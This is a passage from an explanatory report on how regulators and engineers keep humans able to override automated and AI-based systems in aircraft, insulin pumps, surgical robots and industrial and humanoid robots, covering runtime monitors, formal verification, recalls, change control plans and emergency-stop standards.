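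The objection to giving AI any operational authority seems too broad, because autopilots have long made small decisions under supervision and level 2 could include functions no more powerful than those. The black-box objection is stronger, but if regulators insisted on following a network's reasoning from input to output, they could approve hardly any deep networks, even for advice. EASA instead asks for explanations suited to the reader. A pilot needs to know when not to rely on the system, while an accident investigator needs its technical records. Whether this is enough depends on whether pilots can tell from the display that the network is wrong, which developers can test in a simulator.

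### Runtime monitors

A developer can also accept that a network will sometimes be wrong, and limit the consequences. One way to do this is with a runtime monitor, a simpler, separately assured component that watches the AI controller. The standards body ASTM published a method for this, F3269, for drones in 2017 and broadened it to other aircraft in 2021. In its basic arrangement, a complex function flies the aircraft while a monitor compares the aircraft's state with fixed limits. If the aircraft is about to cross a limit, a switch replaces the complex function with a simple recovery function, which might make the aircraft climb, hover or land. The developer can then concentrate the strictest assurance on the monitor, the switch and the recovery function.

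The hard part is deciding when to switch. Suppose a drone must not cross a boundary. It flies towards it at speed v, the monitor needs time t to detect the problem and switch, and the recovery function can slow the drone at a rate a. The monitor has to act no later than a distance

d = vt + v²/(2a)

from the boundary. At 20 metres per second, with half a second to switch and braking of 4 metres per second squared, that is 10 + 50 = 60 metres. If a tailwind halves the braking, it becomes 110 metres. A designer who sets the limit for the worst case will get interruptions on calm days when nothing is wrong, and operators who find these annoying may look for a way to turn the monitor off.

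A monitor works well for limits such as height, speed and distance, which simple code can check. Perception is harder to check. To catch a network that mistakes a road for a runway, the monitor needs another source of information, such as satellite positioning and a map of runways. If the monitor relies on the same sensor as the controller, a single fault can affect both, which is known as common-cause failure. Boeing's redesigned MCAS uses a modest version of this cross-check by comparing two angle-of-attack sensors.

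### What a mathematical proof can show

For some small networks, engineers can prove that every input in a given range produces an acceptable output, rather than only testing samples. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones that commands a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or indicates that no turn is needed. An early version stored its decisions in a table of about two gigabytes. Researchers compressed the table into 45 small neural networks totaling less than three megabytes, so it became important to check whether the networks still gave sensible commands.

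In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues expressed requirements for these networks as inequalities. One was that if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left, the network should command a strong right turn. Their program, also called Reluplex, then searched for a counterexample, an input within the stated range of distances, angles and speeds that would produce a different command. Each network has 300 units that either pass a signal on or output zero, so checking every combination would mean up to 2³⁰⁰ cases. Reluplex avoided most of them by fixing a unit's state only when the search required it. It took between five and six hours to prove the strong-right property for the network tested. It also found a counterexample to another property, about which turns are acceptable when the two aircraft are at very different altitudes.

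The tools have since become much faster. By 2022, the best tools in an annual verification contest could solve each of its ACAS Xu problems within about two minutes, and some can handle far larger networks.

Such a proof covers infinitely many inputs, which no amount of testing can do. But it shows only that the network has the stated property, not that the property is the right one, that the sensor data on the other aircraft is accurate, or that a series of individually sensible turns will prevent a collision. Bak and Tran demonstrated the last point in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (2022). They analysed whole encounters and found cases in which the aircraft collided, even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to each command and an intruder that flies straight.

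Proofs are also harder to use for cameras, because nobody can write "contains a runway" as a condition on millions of pixels the way an engineer can write "closer than 500 metres" as an inequality. However, a tool can often prove that small changes in brightness will not alter the network's output for one particular image. A developer can also combine proof with a backup. Damour and colleagues (2021) proposed keeping parts of the original ACAS Xu table for situations in which the network might not match it.

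### Autoland: a machine that takes over from the pilot

Garmin's Autoland is a backup for the human pilot, whereas the human is usually the backup for the machine. The FAA first certified it in May 2020, on a small Piper turboprop. As far as is publicly known, it does not use machine learning, so it shows how regulators handle authority between pilot and machine rather than how they assess a neural network. A passenger can start it by pressing a guarded button, or it can start by itself if the pilot seems incapacitated. It chooses an airport based on runway length, weather, terrain and fuel, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. A pilot who recovers can cancel it with the ordinary autopilot disconnect button.

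Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air flying from Aspen landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. Early reports of an incapacitated pilot were based on the aircraft's automated radio messages. The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, later explained that the cabin had lost pressure and that both pilots had put on oxygen masks and remained conscious. Autoland had started automatically, and the pilots chose to leave it on. The company cited the mountains, the icing conditions, the unexplained loss of pressure and the system's all-or-nothing design as reasons.

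Autoland worked as a landing system but was wrong about the crew's condition. The cancel button makes such a mistake acceptable because pilots who are well can take back control. However, a pilot confused by lack of oxygen could also use it to cancel a landing that would have saved everyone. The Colorado crew's explanation also suggests that pilots would benefit from being able to take back part of the task, such as the radio or the choice of airport, while Autoland continues to fly the aircraft.

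### The American approach and the joint standard

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. Like EASA, the FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishes between a system that has finished learning and one that continues to learn in service. But it warns against personifying AI and wants people to treat it as a tool, with humans responsible for its use. EASA's term "human-AI teaming" instead implies that AI is a partner. The difference may matter little for a runway detector, but it could matter more in an accident involving a level 2B system, where investigators would have to establish who was supposed to be doing what.

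The FAA also plans to rely on industry standards. The main candidate is a joint document that the American body SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. In June 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* described it as still in development, with a target date of December 2026. If both regulators accept it, a manufacturer could prepare one set of evidence about how it trained and tested a network, and each authority could focus its own review on the intended use and the pilot's role.

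The same paper criticises both ED-324 and EASA's 2025 proposal for lacking a criterion for when the document governing an AI system is structurally complete. The complaint is reasonable, although older methods have a similar weakness. Engineers can use tracing to show that they implemented every written requirement and still not discover that a requirement is missing.

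## Medical devices: insulin pumps that dose themselves and software that changes after approval

The wearer of an automated insulin pump may be asleep or a small child, whereas aircraft regulators can assume that whoever has to override a machine is trained, awake and at the controls. These pumps adjust the insulin dose every few minutes based on a sensor reading, and a large error in either direction can kill. The dosing algorithms now on sale mostly follow equations and rules that engineers wrote, but the certification requirements would also apply to a learned controller.

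### The loop and the ways to interrupt it

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin for several hours can cause ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can lead to seizures and unconsciousness.

An automated insulin system has three parts. A sensor under the skin measures glucose about every five minutes and sends the reading by radio. An algorithm predicts future glucose levels and calculates a dose. A pump delivers the insulin through a thin tube or needle, both as a slow background flow, called basal insulin, and as larger single doses, called boluses. According to the FDA, Control-IQ+, the algorithm in pumps made by the American company Tandem Diabetes Care, can raise, lower or suspend the basal flow and give correction boluses. Users still have to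 enter their meals and confirm the dose, so engineers call such systems hybrid closed loops.

Users can veto meal doses but not the small automatic changes. They can suspend all insulin, cancel a bolus in progress, or switch off the automation and let the pump follow a preset schedule. None of these removes insulin already in the body, which keeps working for several hours, so users have to eat sugar to reverse an overdose. The pilots of the 737 MAX had a similar problem, because the cutout switches stopped MCAS but left its nose-down trim in place.

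The designer also has to decide what the pump does when the sensor signal disappears. The algorithm in the Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump from the American company Insulet, switches to a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to Innolitics, a site that publishes FDA clearance documents. In this mode, the pump delivers no more than the user's preprogrammed basal insulin.

When the current glucose reading is unknown, the programmed rate is the least bad fallback, provided the user has kept the programme up to date. As a rough example, suppose the programmed rate is 0.8 units an hour, the algorithm has raised it to 2 units an hour because glucose is high, and each unit lowers this user's glucose by about 40 mg/dL. If the signal drops out at bedtime and the pump continues at the higher rate for six hours, it delivers 7.2 units more than programmed, enough to lower glucose by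 about 288 mg/dL. Continuing for only 20 minutes would add 0.4 units and lower glucose by about 16 mg/dL. Stopping insulin altogether for six hours would leave the user 4.8 units short and raise glucose by about 192 mg/dL.

### What the standard and the FDA require

The international standard IEC 60601-1-10 covers medical equipment that measures something in a patient's body and automatically adjusts treatment to control it. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020) includes neural networks and adaptive controllers in the standard's scope. The standard governs how a manufacturer develops the controller, with clauses on specifying the equipment, managing disturbances, verifying the controller and validating the complete system. For an insulin pump, a disturbance could be an unannounced meal, exercise or a sensor that reads low because the user is lying on it.

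In a 2020 amendment, the IEC required the equipment to show and be able to log four values: the target, the controller's output, the measured variable and any other patient measurement the controller uses. A user who can see that glucose is falling while insulin delivery is rising has a reason to intervene. The log lets an investigator check whether the controller or the user made the mistake.

The standard's term for a safe state is "fallback mode", which the device enters when it detects a fault and stops operating. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), recommends following the standard and warns that users may trust the automation too much, check it less often, lose track of what it is doing and forget how to manage without it. The FDA therefore recommends that clinical studies record how users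 respond when faults occur and the device enters fallback mode.

Binding US requirements are in 21 CFR 862.1356. In July 2019, Tandem asked the FDA to classify Control-IQ, the predecessor of Control-IQ+, as a new type of device. The agency agreed that December and placed it in class II, the middle of three risk classes, subject to special controls that it published in *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022).

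| Subject | What the manufacturer must provide |
|---|---|
| Clinical performance | Data from the people and situations the device is meant for |
| Use | A human factors study showing that intended users can operate it safely |
| Lost connections | Tests showing that treatment stays safe when a connection drops or returns |
| Connected devices | Specifications for sensors and pumps, which normally need their own FDA clearance |
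| Records | A log of commands, faults, alarms, acknowledgements and connection losses |
| Hazards | An analysis tracing every hazard to a control validated in the final design |

To meet the requirement on lost connections, a manufacturer must show that the system correctly handles and logs events that occur while the connection is down, such as a command or a blocked tube. A test that only switches off the sensor and checks that the pump changes mode would not be enough.

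The list doesn't explicitly require a stop control or set a maximum time for a user to respond to an alarm. The FDA expects manufacturers to determine these through the hazard analysis and the human factors study. Such studies are small, and the agency's general guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Even if all 15 perform a task correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 18% at 95% confidence. These studies are good at finding confusing screens, but they can't establish how often a tired parent will sleep through an alarm.

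Once the FDA had created the device type, other manufacturers could use a shorter route called 510(k), in which they show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to Innolitics, one later manufacturer ran a clinical study designed to show that its controller was no worse than Control-IQ. In December 2025, the FDA cleared a version of Insulet's algorithm under the same regulation (FDA, 2025).

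### What the pivotal trial measured

The main trial of Control-IQ compared it with a pump and sensor that had no automatic dosing. Brown and colleagues published the results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 2019. They randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes, aged 14 to 71, to six months with the automated system (112) or the ordinary one (56). The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10 mmol/L).

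This share rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 14), or about 2.6 hours a day. The automated group also spent slightly less time below 70 mg/dL, so the improvement did not come from simply giving more insulin.

This is far stronger evidence of benefit than regulators usually have for an AI-integrated machine, but the evidence on rare failures is much weaker. Nobody in either group had severe hypoglycaemia. However, 112 people for six months make only 56 person-years, so under the zero-failure rule the true rate could still be as high as one event per 19 person-years. One person in the automated group developed ketoacidosis after the insulin tubing failed. The algorithm cannot correct such a failure by increasing the dose, so the user has to notice rising glucose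 and replace the tubing or inject insulin another way.

### When the pump stops by itself

Recalls provide some of the missing evidence. In February 2025 Tandem found that a new software version could misread the trend in glucose after a gap in the sensor data, if the reading at either end of the gap was above 255 mg/dL. The pump might then give too much or too little insulin. According to FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), which covers 85 units of the company's small Mobi pump, Tandem telephoned each affected customer and told them to turn Control-IQ+ off immediately. The pump would continue to deliver insulin on the user's programmed schedule. (The largest number that fits in one byte of memory is 255, so the fault may have been a storage error, though the FDA's recorded cause is only "software design change".)

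The override suited this fault well because users had time to switch off the defective function and could keep using the pump without it. However, the remedy depended on Tandem discovering the fault and phoning people, because a user who saw a plausible but wrong trend would have had little reason to suspect it.

A second fault disabled many more functions. The Mobi's software monitors the current through the small motor that vibrates to alert the user. Some versions of the software could wrongly detect a fault in the motor and raise a "Malfunction 12" alarm. FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* (2025) says this stopped insulin delivery and cut the pump's connection to the glucose sensor and the phone app. Users had to silence the alarm and switch to a backup method, such as injections. By 4 November 2025 Tandem had reported four serious injuries and no deaths. Some response to a failed vibration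 motor is reasonable, because a pump that cannot alert its user is dangerous, but this one stopped the insulin and also cut off the glucose readings that users needed to manage by hand.

The most harmful of these recalls came in November 2026. Certain Mobi pumps could falsely detect a blockage in the insulin tubing, suspend delivery and sound an alarm. The user then had to acknowledge the alarm and restart delivery. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026), which relays the agency's announcement, gives 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths reported by 28 October. Tandem recommended removing the identified pumps from use and issued new instructions for the others. The failure rate can't be calculated from these reports without the number of pumps and hours of use, but there are too many injuries to attribute to a few inattentive users.

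Suspending delivery makes sense when the blockage is real, because insulin can build up behind it and enter the body all at once when it clears. When the alarm is false, the suspension itself becomes the hazard, because pumps contain only rapid-acting insulin and the body has no long-acting reserve. The user's intervention is then the only protection. The user has hours to take over, compared with seconds for a pilot, but may need all of that time if asleep. Repeated false alarms also make people slower to respond to the next one.

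A human factors study of this pump should therefore include night-time alarms and several false alarms in a row. It should measure the time until insulin is flowing again, since a user can silence an alarm and go back to sleep without restarting the pump. A designer could also let the pump cautiously retry delivery after a suspected blockage, but this would need evidence that retrying during a real blockage could not cause an overdose.

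### What happened when interlocks were removed

The pump should keep its automatic stops. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, killing at least three of them. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that prevented the beam from firing in an unsafe arrangement. In the Therac-25, the company relied mostly on software to do this.

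In their 1993 investigation of the accidents, Leveson and Turner identified a timing error as one cause. If an operator corrected the treatment type within about eight seconds, the screen showed the new setting while parts of the machine kept the old one. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", but operators saw such messages often and could continue by pressing a single key. The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but that machine's hardware interlocks had limited the consequences to blown fuses and lost time.

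The operator's override could not have compensated for the missing interlock, because the screen showed false information and the overdose took less time than a person needs to react. The manufacturer eventually added independent hardware protection. A modern pump needs similarly independent dose limits that still apply if the prediction software is wrong.

### Updates approved in advance

Retraining an AI component changes the product the regulator examined. Under ordinary US rules, a significant change needs a new submission, which can take months. In December 2022, Congress created an alternative called the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission, and the FDA approves the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software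 in December 2024 and a revised version in August 2025.

A plan has three parts. The first describes each intended change in enough detail for a reviewer to judge it, including whether it will reach every device or only some, and whether the manufacturer or the software will make it. The second is a protocol for each change, covering how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against preset limits and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

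The plan normally has to keep the device within its original intended use. If an update fails a test in the protocol, the manufacturer cannot release it under the plan, and it cannot relax the test's limit afterwards without going back to the FDA. The FDA allows, in principle, software that adapts automatically in service, which makes it more permissive than EASA's initial position on safety-related aircraft systems.

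A hypothetical pump, cleared by the FDA for people aged 14 and over, uses a neural network to predict glucose 30 minutes ahead and conventional software to turn the prediction into a dose within fixed limits. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the network on new data from the same type of sensor and age range, but not to change the dose limits. The plan might set these tests.

| Test | Limit | First retrained version |
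|---|---|---|
| Average prediction error, all users | 15 mg/dL | 12 mg/dL |
| Average prediction error, ages 14 to 17 | 16 mg/dL | 18 mg/dL |
| Time below 70 mg/dL in simulation | No increase | Slight decrease |
| Suspend command and signal-loss fallback | Pass every trial | Passed every trial |

The new version is better on average but worse for teenagers, so the company is not allowed to release it. The company adds more data from teenagers, retrains the network and repeats all the tests on fresh data. If the error for teenagers falls to 15 mg/dL and the other results still pass, the company can release the update without a new submission, revise the user information and record what it did.

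Suppose the company wants the same network to detect when someone is eating and give the meal dose without confirmation. This might well improve average glucose, but it would remove the user's veto over the largest doses of the day, and a false detection at night could deliver several units of insulin to someone who had eaten nothing. The plan covers better predictions but not changes to what the user controls, so the company would need a new submission, with clinical data and a human factors study of the new arrangement.

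Past recalls suggest that the hardest part of a plan is foreseeing effects outside the component that changed. In February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of an iPhone app for its t:slim X2 pump. The app could crash and restart repeatedly, and according to the FDA the resulting Bluetooth traffic could drain the pump's battery until the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin. Cardiovascular Business' *FDA announces Class I recall after insulin pump software causes 224 injuries* reported that the recall covered 85,863 devices and that the agency had received 224 injury reports by 15 April. The FDA again recorded the cause as a software design change. Testing only the accuracy of the app's displays would not have caught the fault, but running the phone and pump together for several days might have.

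### Recalls and missing clinical evidence

Insulin controllers are better tested than most medical AI. Lee, Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI-enabled devices authorised by the FDA up to November 2024. They reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in August 2025 that 60 of the devices accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled.

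That association does not prove that more clinical testing would have prevented the recalls. Publicly traded companies accounted for about half of the devices but more than 90% of the recalls, which might reflect wider use, better reporting or pressure to launch early. Many recalls are minor software corrections. Most authorised AI devices analyse medical images, so the figures are weak evidence of how well a person can stop a machine that delivers treatment.

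In another study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues looked for published clinical validation of 521 authorised AI devices and found none for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 had been tested in a randomised trial. Manufacturers may have given the FDA unpublished data, but hospitals and regulators abroad often cannot check it.

The FDA says that every device on its list met the applicable requirements, including a review of whether the studies suited the device's technology and intended use. The 510(k) route often allows laboratory tests instead of a clinical study. This is defensible for a small change to a well-understood product, but harder to defend when a manufacturer adds a learned component and compares the new device with a predecessor that had none. In September 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices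 in actual use, partly because changes in patients, equipment and clinical practice can make the devices perform worse.

Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events involving TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, since its maker added AI in 2021. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, replied that the reports showed only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong, and that there was no credible evidence that the system had caused any injury. The company is right that such reports cannot establish a cause. Investigators would need the kind of log that the FDA requires of insulin controllers, and a record of what the surgeon saw and did.

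### Shared guidance and shared audits

Regulators from the United States, the EU, Japan, China and several other countries write common guidance through the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). In January 2025 it published ten principles for developing devices that use machine learning. One is that developers should assess how the person and the AI perform together, not just the model. A regulator who wanted night-time alarm tests for an insulin pump could cite this principle, but the manufacturer would not have to run them on that basis, because IMDRF guidance has no legal force until a country adopts it.

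The forum's members also set up MDSAP, the shared audit of manufacturers. Auditors check how a company controls its designs, suppliers, complaints and corrections, and they grade the failures they find so that each regulator can understand the result. Canada requires an MDSAP certificate before licensing most devices above the lowest risk class. Since February 2026, the US quality regulation has incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for medical device quality systems, which brings its rules closer to those of the other members.

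An MDSAP auditor could check whether Tandem investigated complaints about false alarms and tested its software updates properly, but does not decide whether the pump is safe enough to sell. To sell it, Tandem still needs clearance from the FDA, a licence in Canada and, in the EU, a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight for many AI devices that need such a certificate. Each authority can accept the same trial data, but neither IMDRF guidance nor an MDSAP certificate obliges it to reach the same conclusion. FDA approval of a change control plan also gives the manufacturer no right to release the update elsewhere.

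### Surgical robots

With most surgical robots, the surgeon decides where to cut. In the widely used da Vinci system, the surgeon moves hand controls and the instruments follow, while software filters out tremor. In a 2024 review in *npj Digital Medicine*, Lee, Baker and colleagues classified 49 surgical robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 86% at the lowest level of assistance, in which the surgeon keeps continuous control. They classed only 6% as having conditional autonomy, in which the robot proposes or plans a procedure and, once the surgeon approves it, carries it out under supervision.

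These more autonomous products do narrow tasks, such as milling bone to a plan made from a scan. Bone is rigid and the surgeon can inspect the plan beforehand, so a veto before the robot acts is useful. Stopping the cutter halfway usually leaves the patient no worse off. Soft tissue moves, bleeds and changes shape. If a robot stops after partly closing an artery, the surgeon may face an emergency and need to withdraw the instruments and take over quickly. An assessor would have to test the stop at several points in the operation, including those where stopping is most dangerous.

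In July 2025, a team led by Johns Hopkins University reported in *Science Robotics* that its research robot SRT-H, which learned from videos of operations, had clipped and cut the ducts and arteries of all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, without a surgeon controlling it. The organs were outside the body, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. Eight successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%.

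The FDA assesses each surgical robot by its type, intended use and risks, and has no separate approval category for surgical autonomy. IEC 60601-1-10 covers only controllers that regulate a variable measured in the patient, such as glucose, so it does not apply to a robot that controls the position of its own arm. A separate standard, IEC 80601-2-77, covers the safety of robotically assisted surgical equipment. The manufacturer of a robot that cuts soft tissue on its own would still have to propose how quickly a surgeon must be able to take over and what condition the robot must leave the patient in, and the FDA would have to accept the proposal.

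## Industrial and humanoid robots: the emergency stop

Stopping a surgical robot halfway through an operation can endanger the patient, but most factory robots are harmless once they stop moving. Engineers have therefore specified the emergency stop in more detail than any other override, including the colour of the button. These specifications are harder to apply to robots that fall over without power and to safety functions that depend on a neural network.

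### What the button does

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, calls for a red button on a yellow background. According to a student summary from Carnegie Mellon University (2021), a single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, and the command must stay in force until someone deliberately resets the device. Resetting must not restart the machine. The stop must also work at all times and take priority over every other function. A truck like Altec's, whose stop could fail in battery mode, would therefore not comply.

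IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop.

| Category | What happens | Allowed as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The circuit cuts power to the motors at once | Yes |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a halt, then the circuit cuts their power | Yes |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a halt and stay powered | No |

Category 0 relies on the least equipment, but a fast arm may coast some distance before its brakes stop it. In category 1 the motors help brake the arm, which is gentler on the machine but relies on the motor controls for a moment longer. Category 2 is convenient for a short pause but unsuitable for emergencies, because the motors stay powered and a control fault could set them moving again.

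People who program a robot arm from inside its safety fence usually hold another kind of stop, a switch with three positions. The robot can move only while the switch is in the middle position. Letting go or squeezing harder stops the robot, because a frightened person may do either.

### Why the stop has its own circuit

Engineers connect the emergency stop button to a safety circuit separate from the robot's main computer, so that pressing it can cut power to the motors even if the computer has frozen or is commanding the robot to move. A typical circuit has two channels, and pressing the button opens a contact in each. Either channel can stop the robot by itself, so the button still works if one contact has welded shut. A monitor then detects the mismatch between the channels and prevents a restart until someone repairs the fault.

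ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by performance level, from a to e, according to how often they fail dangerously. The last column applies the zero-failure rule to each limit.

| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Failure-free test hours needed |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| c | 3 in 1 million | 1 million |
| d | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
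| e | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

An emergency stop needs at least level c, and robot makers commonly work to level d. As in aviation, manufacturers calculate these failure rates instead of testing for that long. They combine failure data for each part with the number of channels and the share of faults the monitor detects. They must also guard against common-cause failures.

This calculation is credible because relays and contacts wear out at known rates. Conventional software does not wear out, so the standard addresses programming errors with rules for specification, review and testing. A trained network can fail to recognise a crouching person without any worn part or faulty line of code.

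### How far away a person must be

Someone in danger may not reach a button in time, so most robot cells have sensors that stop the machine automatically. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the point of detection and the danger zone:

S = K × T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches, which the standard sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking. T is the time from detection until the dangerous movement has ended. C allows for how far someone can reach past the edge of the detection area before the sensor responds. For a laser scanner near the floor it can be 1.2 metres, because a person whose feet are at the edge can already lean over it. (The 2024 edition splits C into separate terms.)

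Suppose a scanner and its safety circuit respond in 0.1 seconds and the robot takes another 0.4 seconds to stop. The distance is 1.6 × 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.0 metres. If a heavier load doubles the robot's stopping time, the distance becomes 2.64 metres. A camera with a neural network that needs 0.3 seconds to respond, instead of 0.1, would add 0.32 metres to the original distance. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 1.5 metres in the original half-second, but the formula allows for only 0.8 metres.

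ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop as a complement to other protection because a robot keeps moving while someone reaches for the button. If a bystander needs two seconds to notice a problem and press it, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 3 metres before it begins to brake.

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, set performance level d as a general default for safety functions. The 2025 edition states requirements function by function, with lighter requirements for a class of small, slow and weak robots. It also adds cybersecurity, since an intruder who can raise a robot's speed limit can make its separation distance from people too short.

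The 2025 edition also incorporates an earlier specification on robots that share space with people, including its limits on the force and pressure of contact. It refers to "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots", which is a sensible change because the same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a knife.

### When cutting power makes the robot fall

A fixed arm stays in place when its power is off, but a humanoid has to keep adjusting its motors to stay balanced. A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, can therefore make it fall onto the person who pressed the button.

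A falling robot can be modelled roughly as a rigid pole 1.75 metres tall, leaning 5 degrees when the power goes. It hits the floor after about 1.25 seconds, and its top lands at √(3gh), or about 7 metres per second, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the robot's height. A real robot would partly fold at the knees and hips. With the same scanner as before, T becomes 1.35 seconds and S about 3.4 metres, measured from the edge of the circle in which the robot could land. The person would have to be about 5 metres from the robot's feet, which is hardly practical for a machine meant to work beside people.

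Most robot standards assume that a machine is fixed in place or stable without active control, according to a report on humanoids by the engineering association IEEE (2025). The proposal for a new standard, published by the British standards body BSI, identifies three gaps: the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot moving around, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites.

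The new standard will be ISO 25785-1. According to ISO, it covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home or shop. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs.

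*How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), by Novanta, a company in the working group, gives a three-year timetable starting in July 2025, which implies publication around mid-2028. The group wants to define safety outcomes and let manufacturers choose how to achieve them. A committee draft was under review by June 2026, but ISO has published only its scope, so outsiders cannot yet tell which stop categories the draft allows or what position a humanoid must reach before its power goes off.

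Leaving the method open makes sense while designs are changing quickly. One robot might crouch, another sit and a third lower itself onto a support. But an outcome such as "does not injure anyone by falling" needs a test that specifies the floor, the load and the robot's posture when the stop begins. Otherwise two laboratories could test the same robot and reach opposite conclusions.

Manufacturers have had to find their own solutions in the meantime. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company first connected its humanoid, Digit, to an external safety controller. The robot fell if communication failed. Agility later put a separate safety controller on board and added a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop safely, as heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains.

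A robot needs both time and distance to make a controlled stop. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures* for its four-legged RBQ tells users to assume a stopping distance of up to about a metre on flat ground, and possibly more on slopes or uneven floors.

Category 1 also weakens the separation between the stop and the controller. While the humanoid slows down and crouches, it still depends on its balance software, which may have caused the emergency. An independent timer can cut the power if the robot does not settle in time, but the robot then falls. Designers could put a simpler balance controller inside the safety circuit, though showing that it meets level d would be much harder than for a pair of relays. POSITRON, which promotes a safety design for humanoids, proposes damping that keeps the robot upright, speed and torque limits monitored in each motor, and protective zones based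 on where the robot could fall.

### What the EU requires from January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, an emergency stop may serve only as a backup to other safeguards. It must work in every operating mode and halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". A category 0 stop that makes a humanoid fall on someone would be hard to reconcile with that last requirement.

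Losing power or a network connection must not create a hazard. This rule is hard to meet for a balancing robot, which can fall when its battery runs out. If the state of the art makes an objective impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible. For autonomous mobile machines, the regulation also requires a way for a supervisor to receive information and stop the machine remotely, as HMS Networks explains in a guide for manufacturers.

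The regulation has additional rules for "self-evolving" machines. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which accompanied the original proposal, questioned whether manufacturers could fully assess the risks of machine learning before sale. Under the final text, such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. The machine must also be able to record data about its software's safety-related decisions, which must remain available for a year.

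Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but the European Parliament's summary of the regulation lists six categories that need third-party assessment. Two of them involve machine learning. One is a self-evolving safety component sold separately. The other is a machine with a self-evolving safety system built in, and only that system needs third-party assessment. An assessor could therefore approve the network that detects people near a humanoid without examining whether the robot falls when the network triggers a stop.

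The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers models that stopped learning before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training and is still hard to predict. Most machine-learning components with a safety function would then need outside assessment. The term could also plausibly cover only systems that keep learning after sale, since the European Union's introduction to the regulation describes machinery that can learn new actions and become more autonomous. But few manufacturers would let a safety function keep learning on a factory floor, so the rule would then cover little.

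A network that detects people may need third-party assessment in any case. Devices that detect people are on a second list, and their manufacturers can avoid this assessment only if harmonised standards fully cover the product. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (April 2025), the representative of the European standards bodies said he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested this might be because few machines use AI-based safety systems. The Commission plans to have a guide to the regulation ready by January 2027, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

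In their *Joint industry position*, industry associations asked to postpone third-party assessment of AI systems by at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which opposed the request, said this period would begin only once the guide had covered the subject. If that happened in January 2027, assessment would start in 2029 at the earliest.

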